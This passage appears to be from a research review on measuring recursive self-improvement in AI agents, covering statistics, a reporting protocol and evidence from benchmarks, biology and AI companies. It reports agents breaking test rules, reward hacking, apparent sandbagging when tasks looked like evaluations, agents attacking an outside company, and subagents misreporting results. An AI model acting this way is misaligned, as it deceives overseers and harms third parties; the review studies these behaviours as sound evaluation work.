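A single violation rate can combine mistakes, forgotten rules and deliberate evasion, each of which needs a different remedy. Forgetting also makes violations more likely in long runs, so per-run rates from ten-hour sessions are not comparable with those from one-hour sessions.

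The rate of violations also depends on how much researchers have already done to prevent them. After early trials in which agents broke the rules in other ways, Rank and colleagues changed the instructions and added the judge. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of reward hacking, notes that several of the benchmark's rules look like patches added after early experiments. The published counts come from the revised test, and the judge may have missed violations or flagged runs that followed the rules.

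### Attempts that did not pay

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents can build other agents. Each agent had 12 or 24 hours to write a program that used a specified language model to solve mathematics, science or programming tasks. While working, it could submit the program for scoring on development tasks, but the answers and final test tasks were kept in a separate container. Only five of the 39 combinations of model and task type beat the average of the human-designed baseline.

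An auditing agent flagged five runs for breaking the rules. There were three runs per combination, or 117 in all, so the rate was about 4% (95% interval roughly 2 to 10%). None of the attempts raised the final test score, because the defences worked, so a measure based on scores would have missed all five.

GPT-5.3-Codex made only 15 runs, and at least three of them were flagged. Each of these three scored lowest among the agent's three runs on that type of task. The attempts to break the rules may have used up time the agent needed for honest work, or it may have broken the rules because its work was already failing.

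Lu and colleagues also ran eight trials in which they withheld the credential that the agent's program needed to call its language model. Seven trials led to clear violations, and in the eighth the agent produced a valid program anyway. When directly told to look for weaknesses in the test, however, agents almost always refused.

The difference between seven violations in eight trials and five in 117 is far too large to be chance. It suggests that a low violation rate under ordinary conditions is weak evidence of how the same agents will behave when a limit keeps them from completing the task. A self-improvement loop could gradually reach this situation if it ran out of permitted ways to raise its score.

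The auditor agreed with a human annotator on all eight trials, but only one of the eight was free of violations, so this check provides almost no evidence about how often the auditor raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 3% of honest runs, it would raise three or four false alarms in 117 runs, which could account for most of the five flags.

Violations can also reach beyond the test, as in two cases that did not involve a self-improvement loop. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and seem mainly to have been trying to understand their test's scorer, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found unsanctioned actions against real people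 and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test that same month.

### Stopping before the limit

Stopping early can distort a growth rate, though it breaks no rule unless the agent was told to use the whole budget. In *PostTrainBench*, GPT-5.3 Codex was allowed ten hours but stopped after an average of 53 minutes at medium reasoning effort, scoring 13.8%. At high effort it worked for 99 minutes and scored 17.8%. When Rank and colleagues raised the limit to 20 hours, agents often stopped before ten had passed. A comparison of the two limits would have shown little response, but only because the agents did not use the extra time.

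In the Meta-Agent Challenge, Lu and colleagues found that agents rarely checked how much time was left and often ran out. Several runs scored zero because the program the agent had written reached its own time limit without saving any answers.

An agent may also behave differently when a task looks like a test. In a 2026 experiment, four coding agents each had three hours to build a program that learns Connect Four by playing against itself, as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero did with chess and Go. The instructions allowed them to stop early only if more work would not make the program stronger. In eight trials, GPT-5.4 consistently used far less time than the other agents.

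The testers then ran 16 more trials with GPT-5.4, using shorter instructions that looked less like an evaluation. The model used most of its time in nearly every one of these. Its programs played about as well as before or somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically clear.

This pattern is consistent with sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), but the testers say it does not establish that the agent was doing so. The new instructions also contained less information, which alone might have changed how the agent worked. In early development trials, the agent had given a different reason for stopping, saying it wanted to save resources.

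When an agent stops before its time limit, its measured rate of improvement is hard to interpret, whatever its reason for stopping. Suppose an agent is allowed three hours. When the task looks like a test, it stops after one hour, having gained 12 points. When the task does not look like a test, it uses all three hours and gains 15. Per hour used, it gains 12 points in the first setting and 5 in the second. Per hour allowed, it gains 4 in the first and 5 in the second, so the ranking reverses. Reporting both rates would at least show the difference in effort.

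A loop that is speeding up could appear to slow down if later versions recognise tests more readily and use less of their time budget as a result. Suppose three successive versions could gain 10, 12 and 14.4 points with the full budget, but use only 90%, 60% and 40% of it. If gains are proportional to the time used, the measured gains will be 9, 7.2 and 5.8 points. No published loop has shown this pattern, but few experiments would detect it, because they run every version under the same recognisable test conditions.

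### Does optimisation breed violations?

One reading of this evidence is that optimisation causes violations, since a loop keeps whatever raises its score and breaking a rule is sometimes the easiest way to raise it. The Darwin Gödel Machine example fits this reading. So does *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), which reports weaker safety behaviour and more reward hacking in agents that changed their own models, memory, tools or workflows, even when they used leading language models. Prompts designed to prevent this helped only partly.

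A competing interpretation is that good grading reduces violations, because a loop that rewards only genuine results will discard agents that fake them. The falling violation rate in AIDE² supports this, and so does the finding by Zhang and colleagues that hiding the checks made reward hacking less frequent.

A simple calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose a violation adds x points to the score if it goes undetected, which happens with probability u. If the grader detects it, the agent loses d points, and every attempt costs c points in wasted effort. Selection then favours breaking the rule when

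u·x − (1 − u)·d > c.

With x = 10, d = 20 and c = 1, violations spread through the loop only if u, the share that the grader misses, is above 0.7. They would spread under a grader that catches 20% of them, but a grader that catches 40% would select against them. In this model, whether more optimisation increases or reduces violations depends on how many the grader catches.

The model leaves out two complications. In a loop with frozen weights, selection can remove a bad behaviour from the harness but not from the language model, so it may reappear on a new task. A strict grader also removes only the violations it detects, so measuring behaviour requires a grader that the loop did not use. AIDE²'s kernel test meets this condition.

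Researchers could tell these interpretations apart by running three kinds of loop with the same starting agent, improver and budget. The first would select changes with a weak grader, the second would use a strict grader, and the third would accept changes at random to show how behaviour drifts without selection. An independent auditor would then measure violations in successive versions of the agent.

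| Change in the violation rate | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Rises with both graders, stays level under random acceptance | Optimisation breeds violations even when grading is strict |
| Rises with the weak grader, falls with the strict one | The effect of optimisation depends on the grader |
| Changes equally in all three loops | The improver's rewrites change behaviour, whichever of them the loop keeps |

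The test tasks should offer every agent the same opportunities to break a rule. *BAITBENCH* suggests a way to do this by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Agents can finish the tasks without taking a shortcut, and researchers know in advance where to look for violations.

The experiment would need many runs. For a comparison of two rates, the rule of thumb applied earlier to the ignition test becomes

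n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p)/d²

runs per group, where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. A fall from 55% to 32% would take about 74 independent cases per agent, roughly twice as many as Srikanth and colleagues had. A rise from 5% to 10% would take about 440.

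## What published studies report, and a protocol that would measure a rate

Few published studies of self-improvement loops include nearly that many runs. Chen and colleagues surveyed which checks such studies include. They searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, up to 17 October 2026. The search found 173 records, 106 of them posted since the start of September. In 114 of the 173, researchers ran a loop and evaluated the result, and in 90 of those they called their own system recursively self-improving.

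### What 90 studies report

| What the study reports | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the development tasks | 81 of 90 | 90% |
| Test tasks that played no part in any selection | 54 of 90 | 60% |
| A comparison that spends the same budget without recursion | 33 of 90 | 37% |
| Two or more audited runs of the whole loop | 20 of 90 | 22% |
| A null control, such as shuffled feedback | 17 of 90 | 19% |
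| Development and audit scores for the same rounds | 10 of 90 | 11% |
| An audit across rounds, among studies that claim accumulation | 27 of 45 | 60% |
| A swap test with matched budgets, among studies that claim a better improver | 4 of 26 | 15% |

Researchers test the final system much more often than the process that produced it, and the 90% figure overstates how well they test the final system. Of the 27 studies that account for the drop from 90% to 60%, 14 also used their test tasks to select something, such as which version to report. Five held out only part of the main result, and eight did not explain how the test tasks related to the loop.

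Measuring an audited growth rate with a known margin of error requires audits across rounds and several runs of the loop. Only six of the 90 studies report both, as well as a budget-matched comparison.

Swap tests are rare, although 23 of the 26 studies that claim a better improver made some related comparison, and the new process did better in 22 of them. But seven of the 23 compared an evolving improver with a frozen one, nine compared something else, such as a changing evaluator with a fixed one, and three ran both improvers from the same start without stating that the budgets matched. The high success rate also calls for caution, because researchers may have left out comparisons in which the new improver did no better.

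Chen and colleagues also found that 27 of the 90 studies (30%) describe a broader scope than they tested. For example, the HELIX paper mentions the co-evolution of model and harness in its title, but the system's developers acknowledge that they do not train an updated model. The count includes papers that mention a broader ambition only as motivation, so the 30% is not a rate of false claims.

### How reliable the counts are

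A language model did most of the coding. To check its work, a person who had not seen its answers coded a random sample of 30 studies. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 entries. A third reader, who did not know which answers came from the model, sided with the person on 174 of these, so the model was wrong on about 19% of the entries. Chen and colleagues then tightened their rules and recoded the remaining studies, again with the model's help.

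The sample includes 22 of the 90 studies that call their own system recursively self-improving. The human-checked figures for these 22 are less favourable than those for the other 68.

| | Human-checked sample (22) | Other studies (68) |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks unused for selection | 45% | 65% |
| Two or more audited runs | 14% | 25% |
| Broader scope than tested | 55% | 22% |

The census therefore probably makes the literature look better than it is, but 22 studies are too few to say by how much. The 95% interval for the 45% figure runs from 27% to 65%, which includes the 60% reported for all 90 studies. The figure of four in 26 is more reliable because an independent coder reviewed every study that claims a better improver.

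Searching by phrase also missed SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, three of the best-known systems in the field, so Chen and colleagues applied the same coding to twenty established works that another survey had picked out. Nine of these (45%) used test tasks that played no part in selection, and five (25%) audited two or more runs. Of the eight that claim a better improver, only STOP ran a matched swap test. These twenty are not a random sample either, but they suggest that the gaps also occur in papers that don't use the phrase.

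### Setting up the measurement

Chen and colleagues propose a reporting standard that lists what a study should disclose for each kind of claim. A protocol for measuring growth can build on this standard by adding graded limits and a log of violations, which the standard does not cover. The coding assistant that rewrites its own harness can serve as the example.

Before the first round, the researchers write down which of the five claims they are testing, on what scale and over what period. For the assistant, this might be the audited gain in log-odds per $1,000 of total spending over the first fifty rounds. They also define "gain" for a loop whose results vary between runs. If the assistant gains 20 points in one run out of four and nothing in the others, its average gain is 5 points and its chance of any gain is 25%. Someone who can afford only one run will care more about the chance of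 any gain. The researchers also specify which version will count as the result, for example the one with the best development score. Eleven of the 90 studies instead report the version that did best on the evaluation benchmark, so luck can inflate their reported gains.

The protocol fixes one budget for each task the assistant attempts and another for the whole loop, including evaluation and rejected changes. A second group of runs uses the same total budget without recursion, for instance by having the original improver repeatedly rewrite the original assistant and keeping the best result. Matching the number of proposals isn't enough, because an improver that has learned to read long notes may use several times as much of the budget on each one.

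The audit tasks stay outside the loop, but their grader needs checking before the tasks are sealed. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) examined the largest gains on twelve benchmarks from loops that rewrite prompts and other instructions. For each benchmark, they picked the one-sentence instruction that seemed most responsible for the gain and added only that to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, this recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

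The sentence usually suited a quirk of the evaluation, such as a grader that treated every spreadsheet formula as an empty cell. After the researchers repaired the faulty evaluations, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Reading a sample of rejected answers would catch many such faults before the run.

The loop saves the assistant at set rounds, say 0, 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50. The researchers audit all six versions after the run has ended, so that no audit result can influence the search.

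Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) did this on a smaller scale in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* Language models built a harness for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, and then revised it twice. The models received feedback from five games, and twenty others were used only for the audit. The study covered nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, with three independent runs of each. Scores run from 0 to 100 and compare the agent's efficiency with that of human players.

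After two revisions, the average score had risen by 8.42 points on the five feedback games but by only 2.80 on the other twenty. A growth rate based on the feedback games would have been three times too high. The 95% interval for the audited gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so there may have been no average gain. Two revisions are also too few to show the shape of a curve.

### Control runs, swap tests and records

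The protocol includes a null loop, whose changes should not improve the system, such as renaming variables. The audit measures the real gain at only a few points, while the development score covers every round. Comparing the two loops' development scores shows how far to trust that score between audits. If the null loop's score rises by 8 points and the real loop's by 9, the development curve contains almost no information about growth.

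Real loops can come close to this. Zeng and colleagues studied eight runs each of two loops, one that rewrites prompts and one that rewrites skills, which are written instructions for kinds of tasks. The loops scored each version once on 18 command-line tasks, so one lucky success added 5.6 points, and these development scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers re-tested every version eight times per task, the changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points.

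The researchers repeat the whole loop, starting from the original assistant each time, and audit each result. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that a calculation of the required number of runs is meaningless if it uses the spread between checkpoints of a single run instead of the spread between independent runs.

**The protocol runs swap tests at set points.** The loop saves its improver at rounds 0, 10, 30 and 50. Each saved improver works on copies of the same starting assistants with the same budget. At least one starting assistant should already give answers the grader can read, to avoid the format problem in the Hyperagents experiments. Another should be about as good as the run's final assistant, since an improver that helps a weak assistant may not help a strong one.

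**The protocol varies one limit in graded steps.** To measure how growth depends on memory, for example, researchers might let the archive hold 1, 4, 16 or 64 earlier versions and keep everything else the same, including total spending.

Researchers log every action that the limits did not permit, and note whether it succeeded and whether it changed a score. They can then calculate the growth rate with and without the affected runs. They also log every human repair, such as the 113 in Wang's robotics loop. Lehmann and Vahdati ruled out such repairs by allowing no human edits or advice between stages. If a new harness failed to run, the same model received the error report and had up to ten attempts to repair it.

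### How many runs a difference takes

Suppose the researchers want to compare two arms, meaning two groups of runs that differ in one respect, such as the improver or the size of the archive. The rule of thumb applied earlier to AIDE²'s ignition test, with s for the spread between runs and d for the true difference, gives the number of runs per arm. Written out in full, it is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)² ≈ 15.7 × (s/d)².

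The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d.

Take an invented case in which the assistant's final score, on a scale from 0 to 1, varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. Detecting a difference of 0.01 then takes 16 runs per arm. Detecting half that difference takes 63, because halving d quadruples n. (Allowing for the fact that researchers have to estimate s from the same runs adds about one run per arm in each case.)

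Part of the spread comes from the audit rather than the loop, and it is cheaper to reduce. Zeng and colleagues separate the two:

s² = τ² + σ²/M,

where τ is the standard deviation in true quality between the agents that different runs produce, σ is the noise in a single audit, and M is the number of times the researchers audit each final agent. In the invented case, let τ be 0.006 and σ be 0.008, which gives s = 0.01 with one audit. Let each run of the loop cost $5,000 and each audit $200.

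| Audits per final agent | Runs per arm to detect 0.01 | Cost per arm | Runs per arm to detect 0.005 | Cost per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | $83,200 | 63 | $327,600 |
| 5 | 8 | $48,000 | 31 | $186,000 |
| 16 | 7 | $57,400 | 26 | $213,200 |

Five audits per agent nearly halve the cost. Sixteen audits cost more than they save, because most of the remaining spread then comes from the self-improvement loop itself. The first case would need at least six runs, however many audits were done.

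Measured values show the same trade-off. Zeng and colleagues ran seven loops a total of 1,030 times on four benchmarks. They also collected 171 published comparisons of a new loop with earlier ones, in which the new loop scored a median of 3.4 points higher than the best earlier loop. None of these comparisons included an estimate of variance. To detect a true difference of that size, researchers would need the following numbers of runs per loop.

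| Benchmark | One audit per agent | Many audits per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet editing | 5 | 1 |
| Questions about office documents | 10 | 5 |
| Household tasks in a text simulation | 19 | 9 |
| Command-line tasks | 23 | 3 |

On the command-line tasks, comparing one run from each of four loops identified the best loop only 33% of the time, versus 25% for random guessing.

An s of 0.01 is optimistic by these measurements, in which the typical standard deviation for a loop run once and audited once was 1.7 to 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark. With a standard deviation of 4 points, detecting a one-point difference would take about 250 runs per arm. *What Broke & Why* reports a similar order of magnitude for reinforcement learning, where its measured spread implies that confirming a 2-point gain would take about a hundred runs per arm.

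Lower run counts in the literature are often for an easier measurement. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends nine runs to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference, but these runs repeatedly test a finished agent, so they don't measure the variation between runs of the loop that made it.

The more ambitious parts of the protocol need even more runs. In the invented case with one audit per agent, comparing two settings of a limit takes 32 runs. Detecting the same overall difference across four evenly spaced settings takes about 60, if growth changes linearly from the first to the last. Testing for compounding means checking whether one improver's advantage is larger than another's. Each advantage is a difference between two arms, so the test needs about 32 runs in each of four arms, or 128 in total.

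At the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of about $22,000 per run, 32 runs would cost about $700,000 and 128 runs about $2.8 million.

### What three runs per arm can detect

AIDE²'s ignition test had three runs per arm, and its result was inconclusive. Srikanth and colleagues attribute this to noise that builds up across both of AIDE²'s loops and to the "prohibitive cost" of more runs.

If the standard deviation there was also 0.01, which is a guess, three runs per arm could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.023, or about 0.031 after allowing for the uncertainty in estimating the standard deviation from so few runs. The main run of AIDE² raised the grade by 0.075 in total, so one improver would have had to beat the other by 30 to 40% of that gain for the difference to be reliably detected. The arms ended 0.002 apart. If that were the true difference, reliably detecting it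 would take nearly 400 runs per arm.

With only three runs in each arm, even a result where every run in one arm beat every run in the other would be weak evidence. If the arms did not differ, chance would produce such a result, in one direction or the other, one time in ten.

Pairing makes better use of a small number of runs. Lehmann and Vahdati compared each final harness with the first version from the same run, which cancels out much of the difference between good and bad starts. With all 27 runs pooled, they could detect an average change of about 6.5 points, but they observed a gain of 2.80 points. By the same inverse-square rule, a study would need roughly 145 runs to detect a true gain of that size.

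Current budgets are enough to detect large differences between improvers. In Hyperagents, five runs per arm were enough to separate the evolved improvers from the initial one, because their median gains differed by about 0.6. Small differences are harder to detect, and they matter most for compounding. An improver that got 2% better every round would be twice as good after 35 rounds, but no test within current budgets could distinguish one round's improver from the next.

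Researchers can partly avoid this problem by spacing the swap tests further apart. If the improver's advantage grows steadily, improvers fifty rounds apart differ five times as much as improvers ten rounds apart, and the test needs only a twenty-fifth as many runs. But with tests this far apart, researchers may learn that the improver got better over fifty rounds without learning whether its progress was speeding up.

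## From the sandbox to open-ended research

Suppose researchers complete this protocol and find that the coding assistant gains 0.2 in log-odds for every $1,000 the loop spends. Expecting a similar rate in open-ended research, where nobody fixes the question, the method or the measure of success in advance, requires five premises. Each could fail in a way that makes the sandbox rate too high or too low an estimate.

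| Premise | Why growth outside could be slower | Why growth outside could be faster |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks represent research | Fixing bugs does not involve choosing which problems matter | The sandbox may exclude work at which the system would improve quickly |
| Scores remain checkable | No quick test can tell whether a new idea is any good | A capped score hides gains above the cap |
| The reachable changes do not run out | Early rounds may use up the easy improvements | Frozen weights rule out improvements that come from training |
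| Costs do not outgrow gains | Experiments on large models cost far more than trial runs | Better systems earn money that buys more computing power |
| Behaviour does not change outside the test | Long runs leave more room for forgotten rules and wasted effort | A system may hold back when it recognises a test |

### Changes of scale and cost

A project at Anthropic shows how a strong result can weaken outside the setting that produced it. AI agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and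 the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

A small scale can also hide improvements. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme model in which a system's capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone leaves it at 100, because there is too little computing power to make use of the better algorithm, while doubling both raises it to 400. A loop with a fixed training budget would therefore reject an algorithm that a laboratory with larger computers would find valuable. Real algorithms are not this extreme, but the economists cite estimates that algorithms for pretraining, the first stage of training, improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale.

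The premise about costs looks doubtful for AI research so far. In the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so a given capability takes a third as much training computation as it did the year before. Research effort, which combines staff and computing power for experiments, has also roughly tripled each year, so one unit of effort produces about a third as much percentage growth as it did a year earlier. Laboratories have kept up the pace by spending more, which a loop with a fixed budget cannot do. They can spend more partly because better models attract revenue and investment, and no sandbox includes that feedback.

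### One short series and two projections

Even if all five premises held, a few rounds would not determine how growth continues. Suppose a loop makes a program 10, 17, 22, 27 and 30% faster than the original over five rounds. Two formulas describe this series, with t as the number of the round:

saturating: y = 60t/(t + 5)

unbounded: y = 24.3 × ln(1 + t/2)

The saturating curve can never reach 60%, while the unbounded curve has no ceiling.

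| Round | Measured | Saturating curve | Unbounded curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 17 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 22 | 22.5 | 22.3 |
| 4 | 27 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| 5 | 30 | 30.0 | 30.4 |
| 10 | – | 40.0 | 43.5 |
| 50 | – | 54.5 | 79.2 |
| 200 | – | 58.5 | 112.1 |

The two curves fit the five measurements about equally well, with summed squared errors of 0.38 and 0.40. Both slow down from the start, so the slowdown isn't evidence of a ceiling. By round 200, one curve's projection is nearly twice the other's.

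Researchers can choose between such curves by writing down each curve's predictions and then running the loop for much longer. At round 10 the predictions are still only 3.5 points apart, a difference that noise in the audit could hide.

### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

Biologists have run this kind of test on twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Every day they transfer 1% of each population to a fresh flask of the same medium, in which glucose is scarce. The bacteria go through about 6.6 generations a day. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations so they can later revive old bacteria to compete with newer ones. Relative fitness, w, is the ratio of the two growth rates in that competition.

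Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, examined the first 50,000 generations. Fitness rose ever more slowly, which might suggest an approaching limit. They compared a curve that has a limit with one that does not. With t in generations, the best fits were

hyperbolic: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

The power law, which never levels off, fitted much better than the hyperbolic curve, which levels off at a fitness of 1.70. When the biologists fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later fitness accurately, while the hyperbolic curve underestimated it.

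In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) then tested the curves on later generations, using more than 1,100 new competitions.

| Fitness gain from generation 40,000 to 60,000 | |
|---|---|
| Hyperbolic prediction | 1.3% |
| Power-law prediction | 3.9% |
| Observed, average of nine populations | 5.1% |

The slowdown did not mean that fitness was near a ceiling, and even the better curve's predictions were somewhat too low. But growth without a limit can still be very slow. If the power law held indefinitely, fitness would reach twice the ancestor's level after about 286,000 generations, or roughly 120 years. Doubling again would take another 420 million generations. The power law corresponds to an exponent of about −9.5 in the growth law described earlier.

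Predicting a curve is also easier than explaining it. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) analyses the same experiment and finds that a slowing fitness curve alone is hardly enough to distinguish between competing models, some of which assume that mutations do not directly influence each other's effects.

The choice of measure matters here too. *The stagnation paradox* points out that higher relative fitness does not mean a newer strain grows faster on its own. When grown separately, the evolved populations produced fewer cells than their ancestor. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, recalculated fitness per daily growth cycle instead of per generation. The long-term trend stayed the same, but the ranking of the populations changed at almost every time point. In a hypothetical case they simulated,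 fitness per cycle levelled off while fitness per generation kept rising.

These extrapolations worked under unusually good conditions. The environment never changed, twelve populations evolved in parallel, and the biologists could repeat old measurements. Even so, the 2015 comparison left out three populations because the standard test no longer worked on them. One had evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the medium that none of the others could use, and the test could not measure this, the most novel change in the experiment. Extending a sandbox rate to open-ended research is harder, because the environment changes as well as the length of the run.

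### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work much closer to open-ended research. In a "shadow evaluation", an agent receives the central question of a paper that is not yet public and writes its own paper on that question. The original researchers then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

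The study gave Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions. The first was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 for its own language model use, extra GPU credit, and full internet access.

Both papers clearly failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the other scored 1. Both also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection without review.

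The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty rented processors without help. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question had expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve.

The agents' research judgement was much weaker. Their first ideas were reasonable and resembled the experts' early approaches, but the agents abandoned these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no detector of the intended kind could work, which the expert who graded that paper called "a huge leap".

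In a sandbox, the loop uses the development signal to choose which version to keep. The nearest equivalent in this study was a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. Because both papers were poor, the study cannot show whether this reviewer would have recognised a good one.

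Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, that agent made the opposite mistake and used up the money in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

The agents also behaved differently from many in the optimisation tests described earlier. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case.

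### What two cases can show

Two failures in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 78%, by the formula used earlier for violations. Before the experiment, the surveyed collaborators' median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%. If each paper had that chance, both would still be rejected 49% of the time, so the two rejections are little evidence against even this fairly optimistic forecast.

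The grades and logs are more informative than the count. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, but the papers graded here were not borderline, and both graders were confident. The same weaknesses also appeared in two different questions and with a second model, so they are less likely to have come from one unlucky run or one bad harness.

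Some features of the study may have counted against the agents. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A fault in the harness forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and the agents lost some context each time. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

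The two cases support the narrow conclusion that agents capable of the engineering still failed at these questions because of poor judgement. They do not provide a failure rate for AI research in general or for newer models. Kirgis and colleagues plan a larger study with stronger models, and they accept that AI research might accelerate even if agents never master questions of this kind.

### What AI companies observe

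Company data cover real research instead of a test, but they reflect the joint work of people and AI. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In a 2026 guest essay on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam notes that Anthropic's chart shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of tasks and completing none autonomously.

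Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. This is compatible with the share of work that AI leads, because that share doesn't measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the overall pace would rise by only 35% (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35). Help with the remaining work would increase it further.

OpenAI's figures suggest that real research tasks are harder for agents than benchmarks imply. Naam reports that OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was estimated at about 15 minutes. From benchmark scores, Naam extrapolates that this length would be around four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long.

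Naam acknowledges that the tasks are not comparable. The factor of 16 is also uncertain, because if success is only 86% on the shortest tasks, a small change in that figure could move the 80% point a long way. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hold down the success rate even if the models were getting better. Naam finds that July's results were similar to the average for the first seven months of 2026, but the OpenAI estimates mentioned earlier for tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October.

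### The case for faster growth

Anthropic argues that AI progress could accelerate even if Claude never becomes good at choosing problems. Major ideas arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling systems up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, work that Claude already does well. If people spend their time setting directions while Claude does the rest, each person can steer far more work. Anthropic says even this conservative reading implies "compounding acceleration".

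The argument supports a large speed-up but not a compounding one. If setting directions makes up 5% of the work and Claude does the other 95% instantly, research becomes 20 times as fast and then stays at that speed, because people still take as long over their 5%. Research would accelerate further only if their share kept shrinking or they made decisions faster. Anthropic recognises this difficulty and reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

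It also argues that judgement may be just another ability that models lack at first and later acquire. To test this, Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had sent a work session in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models to suggest a better next step. A judge model that was given the session's outcome rated the best November 2025 model's suggestion above the human choice 51% of the time, and the best April 2026 model's suggestion above it 64% of the time. This is a sign of improvement, but all of these human choices were weak. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

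Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate in the most open-ended coding sessions rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, as judged by Claude. This measures something different from the shadow evaluations. One session involved finding out why thousands of training jobs were crashing. The engineer did not know the cause, but could easily tell when the crashes had stopped. Research questions have no such check, so a high success rate in these sessions is consistent with the rejection of the two papers.

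### How strong the feedback would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would accelerate by itself, without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In their model this requires

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is set at 1.

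The effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5 when capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. This means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

The effect of capability on research effort must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional index point would have to raise research effort by roughly 15%. To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. They assume that AI brought no clear benefit in February 2025, when the best Claude model scored 16 points lower than Claude Opus 4.8. The effect per point is then

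ln(4)/16 = 0.087,

or about 9%. The product of the three numbers is 0.56, so the feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make researchers nearly 12 times as productive.

The result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. The table shows the product for each combination.

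| Productivity gain from AI | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination gives a product above 1, but its inputs are published values. Faster growth in research effort would lower the product. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The calculation does not include this growth.

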